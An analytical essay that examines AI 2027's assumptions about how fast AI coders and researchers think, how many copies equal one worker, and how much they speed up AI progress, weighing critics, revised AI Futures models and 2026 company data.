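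Waiting for tools has become more of a problem as models write faster. When Cerebras compared GPT-5.6 Sol at two speeds, the fast mode generated tokens up to 14 times as fast but finished professional tasks only 5.6 times as fast. If the shortfall came entirely from steps that don't depend on token speed, such as running programs and loading files, those steps took about 12% of the time at the standard speed and 65% in the fast mode. In that case, even instant token generation would have made these tasks only about nine times as fast as at the standard speed.

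At its top speed of 750 tokens per second, GPT-5.6 Sol writes about 560 words per second, or 56 times Dean's baseline. By that measure, a commercial model has already exceeded the thinking speed that AI 2027 gives Agent-4 in September 2027, but it is not a superhuman AI researcher.

Lifland and Jurkovic treated reaching the required speed and cost as a separate step. Lifland estimated that this step would take another 6.9 months at the 2024 pace of progress, starting from an AI that could already do the work at human speed and cost. In December 2025, he said he had mistakenly reasoned about speed and cost instead of speed and copies. The corrected method gives 0.7 to 1.9 years, depending on the data.

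### How many copies make one worker

*AI 2027* says that 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 coders, or four copies per coder. But it also says, in a footnote, that each coder has the equivalent of roughly eight copies "running under the hood". At that ratio, 200,000 copies would make only 25,000 coders.

The footnote adds that the eight copies may be a mix of smaller or specialized models. Unless some of the helpers run outside the 200,000, this doesn't resolve the discrepancy, because the eight are already counted as full-sized copies. Kokotajlo and Lifland also use four to one, so the eight may be left over from an earlier draft, though nothing in the scenario confirms this.

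Counting several copies as one worker makes sense if a copy's task speed is lower than its thinking speed. In his December 2025 correction, Lifland assumed that doubling every worker's speed is worth as much as quadrupling the number of workers. By that rule, 200,000 copies with a task speed of 15x are worth 50,000 workers at 30x. The scenario's figures would therefore still hold if each copy thought at 30x but lost half of that speed to extra reasoning, failed attempts and waiting. With eight copies per worker, each could lose almost two thirds of its speed.

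But the rule only gives the value of a workforce. Four copies can try four solutions at once or divide a program between them, but they can't speed up a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before.

If eight is the right number, OpenBrain has 25,000 AI coders instead of the scenario's 50,000, each still working at 30x. At the required 30 agents per human researcher, 50,000 coders are enough for a company with up to about 1,670 researchers, and 25,000 are enough for up to about 830.

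## How much faster research goes when researchers think 30 or 50 times faster

In AI 2027, the AI coders of March 2027 think 30 times as fast as humans, but they make OpenBrain's algorithms improve only 4 times as fast as they would without AI. By September, Agent-4 thinks about 50 times as fast as humans and the algorithms also improve about 50 times as fast, but the two numbers match only by coincidence.

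The multipliers come from the takeoff forecast, in which Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate 5x for a superhuman coder, 25x for a superhuman AI researcher, and 250x for a "superintelligent" one, which is far better than the best human researchers. The scenario reaches the last two milestones in August and November 2027. The forecast raises the multiplier exponentially between milestones, so in September, a third of the way from August to November, it would be about 54x, close to the scenario's figure for that month. The higher multiplier is therefore due more to Agent-4 becoming a better researcher than to its thinking at 50x human speed instead of 30x.

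### Why fast coders give about 5x

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide AI research into choosing experiments and carrying them out. A superhuman coder helps mainly with the second. They assume coding becomes about 100 times faster overall, because the coders are fast, numerous and as good as the best human. Writing code then takes almost no time, but the company has no more chips than before, and people still have to discuss results and decide what to try next.

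Their estimate therefore lists ways in which plentiful coding gets more out of the same chips:

| Effect | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Giving the most valuable project all the chips for a while | 1.5x to 3x |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2x to 2x |
| Losing less computing time to bugs and failed runs | 1.2x to 2x |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1x to 1.5x |
| Blind spots shared by all the copies | 0.8x to 1x |

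The largest effect comes from keeping the chips busy. A team that normally has a fifth of the company's chips would go only about 1.5 times faster with all of them, because the chips would be mostly idle while the team wrote code. If coding took no time, the team could start each experiment as soon as the last one ended, and it would go nearly five times faster.

Together the effects come to 5.8x, with a 90% range of 3.4x to 10x. Kokotajlo and Lifland settle on 5x and call it "just a guess". They note that a superhuman coder would also help a little with choosing experiments, which is a reason for a higher number. But the same method gives an implausibly high result for AI researchers, which is a reason to go lower.

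That result is 417x, with a range of 130x to 1,900x. They set it aside because it "feels too high" and used other methods for researchers. The coder estimate relies on this method alone, so the method's failure for researchers weakens it too. A survey they cite also suggests that the method overestimates. When five people from leading AI companies estimated such effects one at a time, their answers multiplied to about 14x, but their direct answers for the total averaged about 5x. If the coder estimate is too high by the same proportion, it falls from 5.8x to about 2x.

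### From 30x researchers to 25x progress

For researchers, Kokotajlo and Lifland start from a simpler case. They imagine that the company replaces all its researchers with digital copies who finish tasks 30 times faster. The number of chips stays the same, so for each hour that a copy experiences, it has a thirtieth of the computing power that a human had. They estimate that this cuts progress per experienced hour to 22% of normal. Thirty times 0.22 is 6.6, which they round to 7x. They then adjust for the other differences between these copies and superhuman AI researchers:

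| Step | Factor | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30x faster on the same chips | 7 | 7x |
| There are 30 times as many workers | 3 (1.5 to 6) | 21x |
| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | 2.5 (1.25 to 5) | about 53x |
| The copies share blind spots | 0.25 to 0.95 | 26x (8x to 139x) |

The 22% figure is slightly wrong. The printed formula, 0.4 to the power log₁₀(30), gives about 26%. Correcting this makes the first step nearly 8x and the final result about 29x, a minor change given the range of 8x to 139x.

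In the formula, the first step equals the task speed raised to the power 0.6, so 15x gives 5.1x, 30x gives 7.8x and 50x gives 10.5x. Halving the AIs' speed would lower the progress multiplier by only about a third. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested a similar rule with a power of 0.55, which METR researcher Kwa (2026) uses in an analysis of Anthropic's code output. By that rule, researchers who are 30 times faster but use the same chips would make progress 6.5 times faster.

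The 0.4 in the formula is the assumed speed of researchers' progress with a tenth of their computing power, and the evidence for it is thin. In an online poll, 185 people estimated how much ten times *more* computing power would speed up their research, and the median answer was between 1.2x and 2x. Only six AI safety researchers, polled on Slack, estimated the effect of having a tenth, and their answers ranged from 0.2 to 1, with a median of 0.6. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 0.4 because they thought researchers at leading companies depend more on computing power. The first step would be 14x with 0.6 and less than 3x with 0.2.

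The factor for talent is based on the answers of eight friends who were current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked them how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25x. Since a real company already has some excellent researchers, Kokotajlo and Lifland took the square root, 2.5x. The factor of 3 for extra workers is their own estimate, based on uses such as watching every experiment and stopping it once it yields no more useful information.

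Kokotajlo and Lifland checked the result against the survey mentioned above. In March 2024, Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI takeoff, and colleagues asked five current and former employees of leading AI companies to imagine 30 copies of everyone at their company, each working 30 times as fast. The respondents expected AI progress to go between 1.5 and 20 times faster, with a geometric mean of about 5x. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this because about half of AI progress comes from using more computing power for training, which faster researchers don't provide. They then multiplied by 2.5 for talent and got 24x, with a range of 5x to 112x.

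They were surprised that 24x and 26x came out so close. But both estimates include the same 2.5x for talent, and only the 26x includes a discount for shared blind spots. The survey's respondents imagined copies of every employee, which would be as varied as the employees themselves, unlike copies of one excellent researcher. The same discount would lower the survey's 24x to about 12x.

Kokotajlo and Lifland note in a footnote that they remembered only after making their estimate that AIs don't sleep. Working around the clock, AIs would arguably be 60 or 100 times faster than a human instead of 30. Lifland would therefore raise the 7x to about 10x, which would lift the final 26x to about 37x. Kokotajlo would leave the 7x alone, partly because longer hours are worth less than faster thinking, and partly because the polls were about having a tenth of the computing power and he didn't want to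 stretch the answers to a hundredth. Applying the formula to the 60x and 100x speeds anyway gives 12x to 16x. The five employees had already taken sleep into account, as instructed in the survey.

### Chips and slow steps

An experiment that needs 1,000 chips for a week takes a week however fast the researcher thinks. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept this, which is why they estimate that thinking 30 times faster makes research only 7 times faster. Some critics think the limit is much tighter. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI companies pay their best researchers very large sums, which would make little sense if the pace of research depended only on chips. They also cite the survey of eight, whose respondents thought that better researchers would speed up progress about sixfold on the same chips.

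In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that even if adding more researchers didn't help, making the same researchers faster "has to count for something", and that many small gains would compound. This is a good argument that the multiplier is above 1, but it doesn't help to choose between 3x and 25x.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from four leading AI companies to estimate whether research labor can substitute for computing power. It could in the baseline model, but when Whitfill and Wu measured computing power by how many experiments it could support at the scale of the largest current models, the two were complements, so extra labor would soon stop helping. The benefit of extra labor therefore depends heavily on whether small experiments can show what will work in large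 models.

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare three companies with the same total computing time, 10 million H100-years. The normal company uses 10 million H100s for a year. The slow one has fewer researchers and uses 500 million H100s for a week. The automated one uses 200,000 H100s for 50 years, which is how long a year would feel to AIs working at 50x. They argue that anyone who expects the slow company to achieve much less than the normal one should also expect the automated one to achieve much more.

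One commenter objected that the slow company has a second handicap, since a training run doesn't go ten times faster on ten times as many chips. The commenter suggested giving all three companies 200,000 chips for 50 years and varying only how much of that time their staff work. The slow company would do better in this version, though still far worse than the automated one. Thinking time may also have diminishing returns, so going from a week to a year could matter far more than going from a year to 50 years.

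Another objection relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a step that takes 10% of a process's time can't be sped up, the whole process can go at most ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the rule limits how quickly a company gets through its current tasks, whereas an AI could choose better tasks. Even if carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up, an AI that picked much more informative experiments could more than double the pace of progress. The reply is correct, but it depends on better judgment instead of faster thinking, so it barely applies to the superhuman coder, which AI 2027 doesn't assume to have better judgment than the human researchers.

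In Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, Steve Newman argues that automating even 80% of software engineers' work would require AI to handle a wide range of tasks, because engineers spend much of their time on things other than writing code. Even that wouldn't make progress five times faster, because progress also depends on chips and data. Newman concludes that a 5x multiplier requires automating much more than 80% of AI research, or AIs with better judgment about which experiments to run. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 5x avoids part of this objection because it comes from using chips better, not from saving engineers' time, but it depends on their guesses about how much better AI would use the chips.

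Newman also doubts that a company could do all the necessary research inside its own data centers. He gives the example of Waymo, which rented a parking lot in San Francisco for its idle self-driving cars. The cars started honking at one another in the middle of the night, which nobody had foreseen. Faster thinking might help engineers fix such a problem, but they first have to run the cars long enough to find it.

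Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch, who expected slower progress. Four of them gave a median of 0.55 years for the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, compared with 0.3 in the takeoff forecast. For the next step, to a superintelligent AI researcher, three of them expected one year instead of 0.3. Yet they estimated that humans alone would need 11.5 years for this step, less than Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate of 19. Dividing the human time by the calendar time gives a rough average speedup of 12x for FutureSearch and about 60x for the takeoff forecast.

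### What the authors changed

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced both earlier forecasts. Its main coding milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff using 5% of the company's computing power. This AI has to match the human coders' combined output, but it doesn't have to be 30 times faster or 30 times as numerous. The new definition of a superhuman AI researcher also drops the 30x requirement. The model keeps the old superhuman coder milestone only for comparison with AI 2027.

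The model combines speed and copies into a single quantity of coding labor. Doubling speed again counts the same as having four times as many workers, so the old requirement of 30 times as many coders at 30x speed is equivalent to about 164x speed with no extra coders. More coding labor lets the company run more experiments, but returns diminish because chips are limited. On AXRP, Lifland recalled that even unlimited coding labor would speed up research by only about 15x in the model, with a 90% range from 2x to about 200x.

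In the new model, AI also speeds up research less before coding is fully automated. This change alone accounts for about two years of the roughly five-year delay in the median date for a superhuman coder. The old forecast assumed that an AI that doubled the speed of research would keep it at double speed forever, although discoveries get harder to make. A programming error also inflated the early speedups.

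Takeoff is also slower in the new model. Under AI 2027's assumptions, each doubling of the progress multiplier took about 70% as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, if only the AIs' judgment about experiments improves, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. Doublings still speed up in 38% of the simulations. Kokotajlo said he wanted to think more about steps that have to happen one after another, since the model assumes that computing power for experiments will be the main limit.

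METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticized the new model for having 33 parameters, and noted that changing one of them, how quickly AIs become able to do longer tasks, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added a method that extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a 2x speedup at the time, with the gain above 1x doubling every five months, and a 20x speedup when the Automated Coder arrives. Those numbers imply that it will arrive about 21 months later, in spring 2028.

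The August update slowed the predicted takeoff further by including the time needed to train a new model before the company can benefit from a better algorithm. Brendan Halstead, one of the three forecasters behind the update, also estimated a 25% chance that unknown delays would stretch takeoff to at least six months.

In an interview that AXRP published the same month, Lifland gave his own median estimate of two years from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, with roughly a one-in-five chance of more than ten years. In AI 2027, superintelligence arrives after nine months, counted from a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder.

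The AI Futures Project published its next scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026, after Lifland had recorded the interview. Its opening, as SmarterX quotes it, describes millions of AI agents working around the clock in 2027. But *AI 2040* recommends that governments delay superintelligence by ten years, so it doesn't replace AI 2027 as a forecast of how fast AI researchers will work.

### Evidence from AI companies in 2026

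Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Using a standard economic model, Kwa calculated that each researcher would get about 2.8 times as much research done (the square root of 8) if researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else. The figure falls to between 2.3x and 2.7x if AI helps more with unimportant code than with important code. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5x. Research as a whole also needs chips, so the 2.8x becomes about 1.8x under Greenblatt's rule.

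These estimates assume that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Correcting for the middle of that range brings Kwa's estimate down to about 2x. People also use AI to write code they would not have written by hand, such as a tool at METR that diagrams the dependencies between a project's tasks. Because engineers would have built less without AI, Epoch AI, a research group, treats estimates of how long AI-assisted code would have taken by hand as an upper limit on the time saved.

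In October 2026, Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* cited a company filing that showed a much larger increase, with each engineer's daily code in the third quarter over 45 times the 2024 level. Kwa's square-root formula would convert this to 6.7x per researcher, and Greenblatt's rule to about 2.8x for research as a whole. But at 45x the result depends heavily on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other research work. Across a plausible range of assumptions, Kwa's model gives 2.75x to 2.9x per researcher for an eightfold rise in code, but 3.7x to 12x for a 45-fold rise.

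Code volume is even weaker evidence of thinking speed, because it also rises when a company runs more copies of a model or the model writes wordier code.

Using ratings from its own models, Anthropic estimated in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This share doesn't measure how much faster research went, but if that 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, the work would go about 1.35 times as fast.

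In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup of its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and its internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate. At the end of November, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both statements could be true if discoveries are getting harder to make, since AI could then be helping a good deal while progress stays steady.
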